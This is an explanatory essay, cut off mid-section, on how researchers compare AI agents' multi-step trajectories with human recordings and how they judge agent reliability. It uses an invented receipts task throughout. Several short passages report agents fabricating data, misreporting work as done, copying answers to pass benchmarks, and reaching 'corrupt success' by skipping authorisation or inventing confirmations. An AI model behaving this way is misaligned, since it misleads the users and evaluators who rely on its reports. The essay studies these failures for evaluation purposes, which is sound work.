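# How AI agents' plans differ from human plans on multi-step tasks, and what the differences say about reliability

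## What is compared, and what reliability means

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step, the model picks an action, such as clicking a button or running a command. Software carries out the action and returns the result, often a screenshot or a few lines of text, to the model, which then picks the next action. Agents browse the web, write code and operate desktop programs. Since people do the same work with the same programs, researchers can record a person and an agent doing the same task and compare the two records.

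Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, were logging clicks and keystrokes long before there were AI agents to study. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one use of such logs, which is to compare a user's actions with an ideal sequence and find where an interface causes people difficulty. In that work, a departure from the ideal pointed to a fault in the software. An agent's departure from human practice is harder to interpret, because it may be a sign of unreliable work but may also be a harmless habit or a better way of doing the job.

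### The receipts task

The example throughout is an invented office job. A worker must enter the amounts from a folder of twelve scanned receipts in a spreadsheet and mail the total to the accounts department. A person does this in six steps: open the folder (O), read the receipts (R), type the amounts (T), verify the total (V), save the spreadsheet (S) and mail the total (M). O-R-T-V-S-M is therefore shorthand for the human method. Each letter covers many small actions. For example, T takes a click and several keystrokes for every receipt.

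The job has a single right answer, so the result is easy to mark. It also has one step that a hurried worker can skip unnoticed (V) and one that can't be undone (M).

### Agents, trajectories and plans

A model on its own only produces text, and its scaffold lets it act. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model. A tool is anything the model can call on to read or change the world outside itself, such as a browser, a command line, or a virtual mouse and keyboard. The loop runs until the model hands in its result or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A test of "an agent" therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states. If an agent never looks at the scans in the receipts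 task, the model may be weak, or the scaffold may lack a tool for viewing images.

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and observations from one attempt at a task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$$

where $s_0$ is the state of the computer at the start, $a_0$ is the first action and $s_T$ is the state at the end. In the receipts task $s_0$ is a desktop with the folder unopened, and $a_0$ might be the double-click that opens it. This notation is slightly idealised. The agent sees only part of the state, usually a screenshot, and a log normally holds what the agent saw.

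That gap matters most at the end of a task, when an agent may report that it has sent an email that is still in the drafts folder. Anthropic therefore separates the transcript, which is the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For a flight booking, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent has written about it. An outcome check tests that final state regardless of how the agent reached it.

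A plan is the set of steps that someone intends, before or during the work, and it may differ from the trajectory, the steps actually taken. An agent can write down O-R-T-V-S-M and then go straight from T to S. Its plan would match a person's exactly even though it skipped V, the one step that guards against a typing error. Descriptions of a step can also mislead. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 work tasks. In one example, a step was labelled as writing a script to extract data from five receipts, when the agent had in fact made up the five entries. People, meanwhile, seldom write down their plans. In practice, researchers therefore mostly compare trajectories and infer from them what each worker was trying to do.

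The reference trajectory is the human record that an agent's work is compared against. It shows how one person did the job. Another competent person might save before verifying, or read and type one receipt at a time, and the recorded person may have made mistakes.

### Why evaluators look past the result

Most agent tests report only whether the agent passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that people draw three conclusions from a pass that it cannot support alone: that the agent has the ability in question, that the ability will carry over to real use, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Suppose an outcome check for the receipts task compares the twelve amounts and the total with an answer key, then looks for the email in the accounts department's inbox. Instead of doing the work, an agent could pass by copying a colleague's finished spreadsheet from the next folder, which will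 not help next month when there is no spreadsheet to copy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* records a similar shortcut in real tests, where agents went straight to websites hosting the answers.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use "corrupt success" to mean a run that reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way, for instance by skipping an authorisation or inventing a confirmation. They tested three models on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and found violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. The upper figure deserves some caution because another language model did most of the judging, and the violations include misstatements to the customer as well as forbidden actions. Even at the lower figure, more than a quarter of the counted successes involved violations that an employer would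 want to know about.

Corrupt success differs from what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, where the agent claims to have finished but the result is wrong. An outcome check cannot catch the agent that copied the spreadsheet, but it catches one that reports sending an email it never sent, as long as it tests the inbox and not the agent's closing message.

A fail mark alone is just as uninformative. An agent that reads, types, verifies and saves correctly, then mistypes the address at M, gets the same mark as an agent that never opened the folder. Anthropic recommends partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is clearly better than one that fails at once. Sometimes the check itself is wrong, as when a grader that expected 96.124991… rejected the answer 96.12.

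*TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a paper on tracing errors in long trajectories, defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one, assuming every earlier step stayed the same and the rest of the run went correctly. The earliest decisive error is the critical one. If the agent in the receipts task types 84 for 48 at T, skips V, and mails a wrong total, both errors are decisive, because either typing the amount correctly or checking the total properly would have saved the run. The typing error is critical because it came first. Comparing the run with the human record, however, would reveal the missing V but might not reveal the typing error, because at the level of whole steps the agent typed the amounts just as the person did.

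Cao and colleagues make a related point about trajectories in general. An ordinary log shows which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs, but not whether the agent's report matches what it read. For example, a log may show that the agent typed 84.00 in the fourth row, but someone has to look at the fourth receipt to check that figure.

Anthropic reports in a guide for developers that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls proved too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers had not foreseen. It advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. This is a good reason not to fail an agent for departing from O-R-T-V-S-M, but a much weaker reason not to examine the departure. The guide also tells developers to read transcripts from many attempts, and its sample test for a refund agent requires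 a call to the tool that verifies the customer's identity. This suggests that a few steps are required and the agent can choose the rest, and that a human recording alone does not show which steps are required.

### The four dimensions of reliability

Average success is the usual measure of an agent, but it doesn't show much about whether anyone can depend on it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They based these on how aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control judge dependability.

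Consistency is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions. A consistent agent given the same folder on Monday and Tuesday gets the total right on both days or wrong on both. Rabanser and colleagues also include the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. An agent that sometimes saves before mailing and sometimes mails before saving may produce the same total every time, but a crash between the two steps would leave the total saved but not mailed on some days and mailed but not saved on others.

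Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, the mail program might take a minute to respond, the spreadsheet's columns might be in a different order, or the request might be worded "send the sum" instead of "mail the total".

Predictability concerns whether a user can judge which results to trust from the agent's stated confidence. If one receipt has faded, a useful agent reports the total with low confidence. Predictability has two parts, and an agent can have one without the other. Calibration means that results given with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. Discrimination means that right results get higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent that reports 90% confidence for every folder and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which folders to recheck.

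Safety, in the narrow sense used here, means limiting the harm done when something goes wrong. An agent that deletes the original scans, or mails them to a customer, does far more harm than one that swaps two digits in a total, which somebody can correct. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by combining how often violations occur with how severe they are. They leave this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster among many uneventful runs.

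The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps these four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability is roughly whether such a system can recover from an error, and governability is roughly whether people can keep it under control.

An example with two imaginary agents and 100 folders of receipts shows how much reliability differs from average success. Agent A always fails on the same ten folders, the ones with handwritten receipts, and never on the other ninety. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any folder, independently on each attempt.

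| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Folders right in all of 3 runs | 90 | about 73 |
| Folders right in all of 10 runs | 90 | about 35 |
| Folders right at least once in 10 runs | 90 | practically all 100 |

B's figures in the middle rows are 0.9³ and 0.9¹⁰, each multiplied by 100. We can't expect a single run over the folders to distinguish the two agents, and a test that counts the best of ten attempts would rank B higher. An employer would probably still prefer A, because once the pattern of its failures is known, a person can take the handwritten receipts and A can do the rest. Rabanser and colleagues stress that work can't be divided this way when failures are unpredictable. B's failures are unpredictable, so someone would have to check every folder it processes.

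B's failures, however, are easier to detect, because a second run will usually come out differently from a failed first one. A may be perfectly consistent on a handwritten folder and still return the wrong total every time, so rerunning it would not reveal the error. Consistency is therefore useful only if there is also a way to know where the failures are. Real agents fall somewhere between A and B, and their repeated runs are seldom fully independent.

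Researchers define reliability differently. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define it as the probability that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at a task, which mixes consistency with ability. An agent that always fails scores zero by their definition, while Rabanser's group would call it fully consistent.

An agent that never fails is consistent by default, so the distinction would disappear if agents improved enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the work, but they think unpredictable failures will stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work only when success rates reach between 99.9 and 99.999%. That threshold is a judgement, not a measurement, and it would be far too strict for work that a person checks. More consistency is also not always better for tasks such as brainstorming, where an assistant should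 offer different ideas each time.

### Two questions that need separate answers

The comparison has to establish both whether an agent works as people do and whether it works reliably, and each question needs different evidence. To judge how closely the agent's work resembles a person's, researchers need a recording of a person doing the task and a method of matching that person's steps to the agent's. They can judge reliability without a human recording, but they need repeated runs of the same task, some of them under altered conditions, along with the agent's stated confidence and an inspection of any damage it did.

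An agent can follow much the same steps as a person and still be less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, yet the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the human workers'. The agents were 2025 systems, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about current ones, but the same kind of failure is still possible. One of the agents could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. In the letters used for the receipts task, its run would be written O-R-T, much like a person's.

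It is also a mistake to assume that an agent is unreliable because its actions differ from a person's. An agent that extracts all twelve amounts with a short program never types a figure by hand, so its detailed actions look nothing like the human recording, but it may well make fewer slips than the person did.

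## Recording people doing the task

Deng and colleagues published Mind2Web, an early collection of human recordings for web agents, in 2023. They recorded people doing tasks on real websites and stored the pages and actions so that others could test agents on the saved copies. Later collections differ in who demonstrates the task, what the recorder keeps, which tools the demonstrator may use and how much of the path counts as the reference. These choices affect how a difference between an agent and the reference can be interpreted.

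### Who demonstrates

Wang and colleagues hired three workers for each of their 16 tasks through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They looked for people with a relevant education who were doing that kind of work at the time, and screened them by portfolio and client ratings. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a logo, and the workers charged $24.79 per task on average. This design comes close to showing how a competent employee would do the job, but they did not control the workers' level of expertise, which varied.

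Researchers can also do the tasks themselves. WebArena is a test of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. For *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) completed 794 of them and recorded each action and the name of the element they acted on. They left out the other 18 because they were unsure how to complete them. This method is inexpensive and gives uniform records, but researchers who have done hundreds of tasks on the same few sites know them far better than an ordinary user does. The omitted tasks may also be the ones where ordinary users would have differed most, although some WebArena tasks are impossible by design.

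Recordings also depend on how the demonstrator operates the computer. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks. In a later analysis of 30 of those tasks, they found that blind users, who worked by keyboard and screen reader, needed an average of 9.7 actions each time they navigated to something, compared with 1.3 for sighted users. An agent that can only use the keyboard would therefore look very inefficient compared with a sighted person using a mouse, mostly because of the keyboard.

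### What the recorder keeps

Wang and colleagues' recorder logged every mouse and keyboard action and took a screenshot with each one, so that the human records had the same parts as an agent's trajectory. The raw records averaged 5,831 actions because each key press counted separately. Merging consecutive key presses and scrolls, and treating two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double click, cut the average to 981. The agents' trajectories averaged 34 steps. Much of the remaining gap comes from what counts as one action, since an agent can enter a whole file in a single action while a person types it phrase by phrase.

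The recorder for the A11y-CUA dataset also kept screen video, system audio and the interface element under the cursor. The element helps identify what a person clicked, since coordinates are of little use once a window has moved. The video helps in interpreting pauses.

None of these recorders captures what the demonstrator was thinking, so some teams use a language model to fill the gap. He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, gave a model the task, the screenshot and the person's action, and had it write the reasoning that might have led to that action. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a similar procedure. Both teams wanted material for training agents, and plausible reasoning may be good enough for that, but it is poor evidence about human plans because it is a model's guess.

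In the receipts task, this problem mostly affects V. A worker who has typed twelve amounts may look at the total for eight seconds and then save. The log shows the same gap between T and S whether the worker was verifying the total or reading a message on a phone. The simplest remedy is to replay the video with the worker straight afterwards and ask what they were doing.

### Free or fixed tools

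Wang and colleagues let their workers use any software they liked. For the same data-processing step, some people used Excel and others used a Jupyter notebook, a program for running code in small pieces. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) were stricter in *OSWorld-Human*, where they wrote reference paths for OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. Except in the operating-system tasks, they avoided scripts unless the task's original source used one, because they thought a typical user would not write them. They did allow keyboard shortcuts.

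Letting people choose their tools gives a better picture of how they work, but it makes two records harder to compare step by step. Fixing the tools makes the comparison easier but partly determines its result. If the receipts task forbids people from using scripts, the finding that people type the amounts while agents extract them with a program partly reflects that rule.

The wording of the task also affects which plans people produce. The A11y-CUA tasks state the goal without listing the steps, because the researchers wanted to see different strategies. Workers told to "open the folder, read the receipts, type the amounts" will all produce O-R-T.

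### One path, several paths or essential states

Shahnovsky and Dror recorded one human path per task and scored agents partly on the share of the human steps they also carried out. They tested two agents, one that chose each action as it went and one that wrote a full plan first. On the tasks it completed successfully, the planning agent matched 63% of the human steps, compared with 89% for the other agent. A language model did the matching and may have missed some pairs, but many of the human steps were probably unnecessary for success.

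OSWorld-Human also gives a single path for each task, but two computer science graduate students constructed these paths rather than recording people's natural behaviour. They took the steps from the forum answers that many OSWorld tasks draw on, or worked them out and compared the result with the benchmark's finished files. They made two passes, checked each other's work, and then performed every path in the test environment to confirm that it passed. They aimed for the fewest steps a person would see as necessary. This minimum depends on what counts as a step. Spreadsheet tasks took an average of 13.2 single actions, or 4.5 steps when the students grouped actions that a user could carry out from the same view of the screen.

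When several people are recorded doing the task, an agent needs to resemble only one of them. For instance, an agent that saves the receipts spreadsheet before verifying the total matches the recordings if one of the workers did the same. The recordings can still lack a good method that none of the workers used.

A third kind of reference drops the path and keeps only the intermediate states that a successful attempt has to reach. In Mind2Web-Live, a successor to Mind2Web that runs on live websites, experts marked these states, called key nodes. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) turned the key nodes of the benchmark's 104 test tasks into readable plans of about three subgoals each. Even these expert-based plans are partly machine-written, because a language model wrote them and the researchers then corrected steps that omitted a requirement or were too specific,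 such as going straight to a particular link.

Key nodes leave the agent free to choose its own route between them. This suits much of the receipts task, where the spreadsheet must contain the twelve correct amounts, the file must exist on disk, and the email must reach the accounts department. But verifying a correct total changes nothing in the spreadsheet, so the verification step, V, would probably not be a key node. Researchers who want to know whether agents check their work also need recordings of the path.

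| Reference | Who made it | Tools | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three freelancers per task, 16 tasks | Free, including AI | Three recordings per task |
| Shahnovsky and Dror | The researchers, 794 tasks | The WebArena websites | One path per task |
| Abhyankar and colleagues | Two graduate students, 369 tasks | Scripts mostly excluded | A shortest path per task |
| Mind2Web-Live | Experts, 104 test tasks | Live websites | Essential intermediate states |

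### How much people differ from one another

A difference between an agent and a person is informative only if it is larger than the usual difference between two people. Wang and colleagues compared the workflows of people who used no AI by grouping their raw actions into larger steps and pairing up the steps. They found that 84.0% of the steps in two people's workflows matched.

The 83.0% match between people and agents in the paper's main text is practically the same as the match between people. The appendix does suggest a difference, with 74.6% for all person-agent pairs and 83.5% for all pairs of people. But when Wang and colleagues kept only the agents that reached the end of the task and the people who worked without AI, the match between these two groups rose to 84.4%. Much of the apparent difference in method therefore seems to come from agents that got stuck.

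How much people vary also depends on how finely their actions are divided. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues lined up pairs of records of the same task and counted the positions at which they agreed. Agreement between sighted users was 52.9 out of 100 when the records were divided into single clicks and key presses, and 72.0 when they were divided into methods such as opening, editing or searching. Three screen-reader users took 42, 70 and 100 actions to convert a spreadsheet to another format. The one who took 42 knew that F12 opens the "Save As" window.

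The same researchers also compared pairs of records by how often short runs of steps appeared in both. At the level of methods, an agent scored 73.5 against sighted users, while sighted users scored 76.8 against each other. At the level of clicks and key presses, the agent scored 42.8, while sighted users scored 86.2 against each other. The agent's methods were about as close to a person's as another person's would be, but it operated the computer in an unusual way.

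People also differ in whether they check their work. In one task, the sighted users verified the result and closed things they no longer needed, while the blind users did neither. A recording of the receipts task without a verification step might come from either a careless worker or an ordinary one.

People hardly differ on very short tasks. For *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had one person record 2,910 small web tasks, such as filtering a table, and two more people repeat 278 of them. Depending on the pair, two people took exactly the same number of steps on 71 to 84% of the repeated tasks. But the recordings averaged only 2.7 steps, which leaves little room to differ, so people may not agree as often on a job that takes an hour.

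### When the human used AI

Wang and colleagues found AI tools in 24.5% of the human workflows they collected. Three quarters of the people who used these tools did so for single steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, and their workflows still had a 76.8% match with those of unaided workers. The rest had an AI tool do the whole task, then reviewed and debugged its output. Their workflows had only a 40.3% match with those of unaided workers, well below the agents' match.

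The 40.3% figure is fragile because it comes from roughly three people. A quarter of the 48 workflows is about twelve, and a quarter of those is three. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the people who automated everything were already less skilled at the task. The direction is still easy to believe, because reviewing a draft is different work from producing one.

If the receipts worker uploads the scans to a chatbot and pastes the amounts into the spreadsheet, a model has done R and most of T. Comparing an agent with this recording then largely means comparing one model with another. Researchers can ban AI tools and enforce the ban with checks, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) does for the annotators who grade agents' steps. The recordings would then show only unaided work, which is perhaps becoming less typical. A ban makes sense for studying specifically how people work without AI, but for most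 purposes it seems better to allow the tools, log their use, and report the unaided, partly aided and automated recordings separately.

### How references go wrong

A shortest path is a reasonable standard for efficiency, and Abhyankar and colleagues use theirs that way, but it misleads readers who take it for normal human behaviour. An agent that needs twice the minimum number of steps may be no slower than a person who opens the wrong menu first. Guan and colleagues also favour shorter paths, since they recorded each task twice, kept the shorter pass and removed accidental resets. But they present the results as practical references and do not claim they are optimal. *OmniGUI* (2026), a smartphone benchmark, calls its 709 human demonstrations optimal, although a single successful run by an expert cannot show that no better one exists.

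The OmniGUI annotators also invented the tasks they demonstrated. Someone who invents a task usually knows where the right setting is and goes straight to it, while an agent new to the task has to search. The agent's searching then looks like a difference from human behavior, even though a person new to the task would have searched too. To guard against this, one person could write the task and another, who has not seen the solution, could demonstrate it.

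Cleaning the recordings can remove behaviour that a comparison between people and agents needs. The two annotators who recorded 312 tasks for He and colleagues could discard an unsatisfactory run, or change the task description afterwards to fit what they had done. For example, an annotator who forgot to send the email could delete "mail the total" from the task and submit a record with no visible mistake. The researchers then filtered out steps that contained errors. This cleaning is harmless when the recordings are used to train an agent on correct actions, but it makes people look more accurate than they are.

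*OpenCUA* (2025) questions keeping only correct steps even for training, because a model that never sees mistakes has little chance to learn how to notice and repair them. The demonstrations in *Qwen-CUA*, which people made on desktops set up with personal files and settings, include recoveries from errors and checks of the final result. Researchers comparing agents with people should keep the failed human runs and apply the same outcome check to both groups, so that they don't compare all of the agent's runs with only the successful human ones.

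Recording too few people is perhaps the most common fault. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), four people marked the positions of moving dots. Three averaged between 71 and 118 steps, while the fourth averaged 392 and placed the dots differently from everyone else. The researchers excluded the fourth person, which they could justify only because they had the other three. A team that recorded only one of the four would have had a one-in-four chance of using that person as its reference, and could not have known that the record was unusual.

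### How many people to record

Suppose that a share $p$ of competent workers uses a certain method. If researchers pick $n$ workers at random, the chance that none of them uses it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to a method that one worker in four uses, such as saving the receipts spreadsheet before verifying the total.

| People recorded | Pairs of people to compare | Chance of missing the method |
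|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 10 | 24% |
| 10 | 45 | 6% |

You can't measure how much people vary from one recording, and if two recordings differ, you can't tell which is unusual. Three people per task is therefore a sensible minimum, and it can be enough for conclusions about an average over many tasks. It is too few to show that an agent's approach to one particular task is unusual, because three recordings would miss our example method 42% of the time. Five to ten people would be better for that. At the rates Wang and colleagues paid, ten recordings of one task would cost about $250.

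Even ten recordings are not enough to establish which steps are required, because all ten workers might habitually take the same unnecessary step. Someone who knows the job has to judge that separately.

It also helps to have some people repeat the task after a few weeks. Researchers run agents many times to measure their consistency but usually record each person only once, so they cannot tell how much of the difference between two people comes from each person's ordinary variation between attempts. An immediate second attempt is less useful because the person has just practiced the task.

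Published human baselines often lack the details readers need to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks that test models on questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those had a stated time limit. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, should state the number of human participants and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. For agent tasks, researchers should also state how they found the demonstrators, whether the demonstrators had seen the task before, which tools they could use, whether they used AI, and which recordings were edited or thrown away.

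## Turning both records into comparable steps

Even after merging, the human recordings that Wang and colleagues collected averaged 981 actions, 29 times as many as the agents' trajectories. In the A11y-CUA recordings, where Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues counted the same kinds of mouse and keyboard events for both, the agent instead made more than sighted users, about 105 per task compared with 73. The two studies used different tasks and agents, but much of the contradiction comes from what each log records as one action.

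Raw sequences are no easier to compare. In the receipts task, a person's record might show a click and then two key presses, while an agent that works by running programs leaves a command and its output, so the two records have no action in common. A single agent action can also include several steps. For agents that work through a command line, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tells annotators to treat each recorded tool call as indivisible and, if one call both finishes the work and checks it, to mark it as including both. By the same rule, a script that reads the scans, fills in the spreadsheet and saves it should get the labels R, T and S. If it gets only one label, the agent will seem to have skipped two steps.

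### Cutting a recording into subgoals

Wang and colleagues used a method they call workflow induction, which turns a recording into a list of subgoals, each with a plain-English name and its actions. They applied the same procedure to people's and agents' recordings.

It starts by looking for sudden changes on the screen. For each pair of consecutive screenshots, the software computes the mean squared error

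$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of the same pixel in the two images and $N$ is the number of pixels. A large value, such as when a browser gives way to a code editor, marks a possible boundary between steps. This produces too many pieces, because zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then merges neighbouring pieces that belong together. For example, widening a column, making the header bold and adding borders become one step of formatting a sheet. According to the paper, the model merges pieces with consistent states, tools and goals, but the published prompt tests only whether two screens focus on the same software. Applied literally, this test would merge typing the amounts (T), verifying the total (V) and saving (S) into one step, since all three happen in the spreadsheet.

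Finally, the model builds a hierarchy of subgoals from the bottom up by naming small groups of actions, summarising those names into larger subgoals, and continuing until it reaches the whole task. Wang and colleagues worked upwards because this gave the larger subgoals more accurate names. Even if T, V and S form one step at the top of the hierarchy, they may still be separate one level down.

### Four linked levels

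Free-text names have a drawback when there are many recordings. A model may call the same step "enter expenses" in one record and "fill in spreadsheet" in another, and someone then has to decide whether they match. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues designed MAP, short for Multi-level Action Parsing, to avoid this by choosing most labels from fixed lists. It gives every action a place at four levels:

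- **Operations** are the physical inputs, such as a click, a scroll, a key press or a keyboard shortcut.
- **Functions and consequences** describe what an input did in the interface and what changed. Selecting a button may close a dialog box, for instance.
- **Methods** group neighbouring actions that serve one immediate purpose, such as opening a file or editing text. Each method comes with the item it concerns and the kind of program it happens in.
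- **Goals** group methods that serve the same larger objective.

Rules assign the operations and functions with the help of a dictionary of about 400 keyboard shortcuts, because the same keys can type a letter in one place and move to a heading in another. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, assigns the methods, goals and item names. It picks each method from a list of 13 plus "unknown", but words the goals and item names freely because they depend on the task.

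The table applies MAP's definitions to two ways of saving the receipts spreadsheet.

| Level | Pressing Ctrl+S | Clicking the Save button |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Shortcut | Primary click |
| Function and consequence | Program command, saves file | Select button, saves file |
| Method | Edit amounts in spreadsheet | Edit amounts in spreadsheet |
| Goal | Record the receipts | Record the receipts |

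The two records differ at the level of operations, agree on the consequence, and are identical from methods upward.

The same example shows that a fixed list can lose steps. Saving is listed as a consequence but not as a method, so S gets counted as part of editing. "Verify" is a listed method, but the prompt tells the model not to start a new segment for verification, so V may be lost too. Sending an email also has no method, so M has no label of its own. This is probably because the method list came from a subset of the A11y-CUA recordings, where the "email client" label never occurs.

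Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that 99.2% of the fixed-list fields in those recordings received a label other than "unknown". The lists are therefore broad enough to describe most actions, but they may not distinguish between the steps that matter for a particular comparison.

### How the level changes the answer

The default agent in the MAP comparison used a mouse and keyboard at normal screen size and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. The table gives the agent's pattern similarity with sighted users at all four levels. This score is based on the short runs of steps they share. The researchers scored functions and consequences in two versions, which is why that row has two figures.

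| Level | Agent and sighted users | Sighted users with each other | Sighted and blind users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 42.8 | 86.2 | 33.2 |
| Functions and consequences | 51.1, 41.5 | 72.1, 61.1 | 41.1, 27.7 |
| Methods | 73.5 | 76.8 | 72.5 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 77.5 | 74.7 |

The agent's score is half of what sighted users score with each other at the level of operations, and 96% of it at the level of methods. Both results are correct, but neither is very informative unless the level is stated.

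The last column is a reason to read the method scores cautiously. Blind and sighted users operate a computer in very different ways, but their method scores are almost the same as the agent's. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also sorted the records into two clusters and measured how well separated these were, on a scale where higher means more distinct. For pattern similarity, the separation was 0.77 for operations but 0.06 for methods. They also used a classifier to identify which of the 18 people and agents had produced a record. It was right 43.3% of the time from functions and consequences but only 13.0% of the time from methods, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

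So almost everyone looks alike at the method level, probably in part because the list of labels is short. Opening and editing alone made up 55% of the agent's methods and 56% of the sighted users', and two workers who mostly open and edit things will share many short runs of labels whatever they are doing. Scoring pairs of records from different tasks would be a useful control. If those pairs also reached 60 or 70, we could learn little about the agent's approach from a same-task score of 73.5.

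Coarse labels can also reveal differences. In 7 of the 30 tasks, blind and sighted users were less similar at the level of methods than at the level of operations. In one task, the similarity score fell from 82.3 to 42.1 because the sighted users did extra steps that looked like ordinary clicks in the raw record.

The match between people and agents also depends on level in Wang and colleagues' hierarchy. The 83.0% figure was for top-level steps. One level down, the match was 34.9% with people who used programs for the step and 7.1% with people who didn't.

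An agent can also match humans closely at a coarse level and still fail. The default agent completed 78.3% of the 60 A11y-CUA tasks, compared with 99.2% for sighted users. One recurring fault was omitting the final confirming action, such as clicking "Save" when exporting a document to PDF. A run with this fault could well have the same methods as a successful one, since they differ by only one click.

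### How accurate the labels are

To test MAP, researchers hand-labelled 30 records containing 2,342 actions and compared their labels with the software's. Agreement ranged from 77.3% to 87.3% across the five kinds of label that the model chose from fixed lists, and was 79.5% for methods.

Most of the errors in methods came from where the model divided the record into steps. The researchers inspected 136 errors in methods. In 38.2% of them the model had shifted a boundary, in 36.8% it had merged two steps, and in 18.4% it had split one. Only 6.6% had the right boundaries and the wrong method. Some of the boundary errors are disagreements between two defensible readings. Opening the "Save As" window, for example, could reasonably end the step of opening a file or begin the step of converting it.

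Labeling errors still affect the similarity scores. Suppose two workers do the same thing, and the software labels each action correctly 80% of the time, independently in each record. Both labels will be correct for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the actions, so identical work will look different. In practice the errors are not independent, because a model may make the same mistake in both records. This can make the records look more alike than they should. This is another reason to compare an agent's score with the similarity score between people, not with 100.

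That comparison is fair only if the labels are about equally accurate for both groups, and they may not be. Agreement on methods was 93.0% for the default agent's records but 82.6% for the sighted users' records. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only five agent records and ten from sighted users, but it is large enough that a study should check whether accuracy differs between the groups.

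Wang and colleagues checked their labels in another way. They asked a language model whether the actions in each step were consistent with its name, and whether the step was distinct from its neighbours. Agents' steps passed 95.6% of the consistency checks and 98.1% of the distinctness checks, and people's steps passed 92.8% and 83.8%. The researchers then compared the model's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

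$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values were 0.637 for consistency and 0.781 for distinctness, which researchers usually call substantial. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also written the names it was checking.

A later test was much less favourable. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same toolkit with a newer model on 38 of the original human recordings. They asked two other models whether each step description faithfully summarised what had happened. GPT-5.5 accepted 30.3% of the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 68.6%. The toolkit also produced over 100 steps per recording, and the two models judged only 18.4% and 29.5% of them to be at a suitable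 level of detail.

Jiang and colleagues were promoting their own method, which scored 74.9% and 87.8% on the same question, although two of them had also worked on the original toolkit. The 38-point gap between the judges is a reason not to rely on either figure. People also found such judgements difficult. Two annotators who checked the new method's output agreed 85% of the time, but their kappa was 0.48, which implies that chance would have produced about 71% agreement.

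These results weaken confidence in automatic step names, but they don't overturn the 83.0% match between people and agents, because Wang and colleagues corrected the pairing of steps by hand.

Labels are least reliable where a recording is messy. Jiang and colleagues found people correcting errors in 89% of the recordings. In stretches dominated by error correction, GPT-5.5 rated the step boundaries well supported 59.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% in clean stretches. A comparison that depends on how people recover from mistakes therefore uses some of the least reliable labels.

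They counted each of an agent's tool calls as one step, because a call such as reading a file already has a recognisable meaning, but used a model to group people's clicks and key presses into steps. This is sensible for describing each record separately, but risky for comparing them, because a difference in the number of steps may come from using two procedures.

### When a label repeats the instruction

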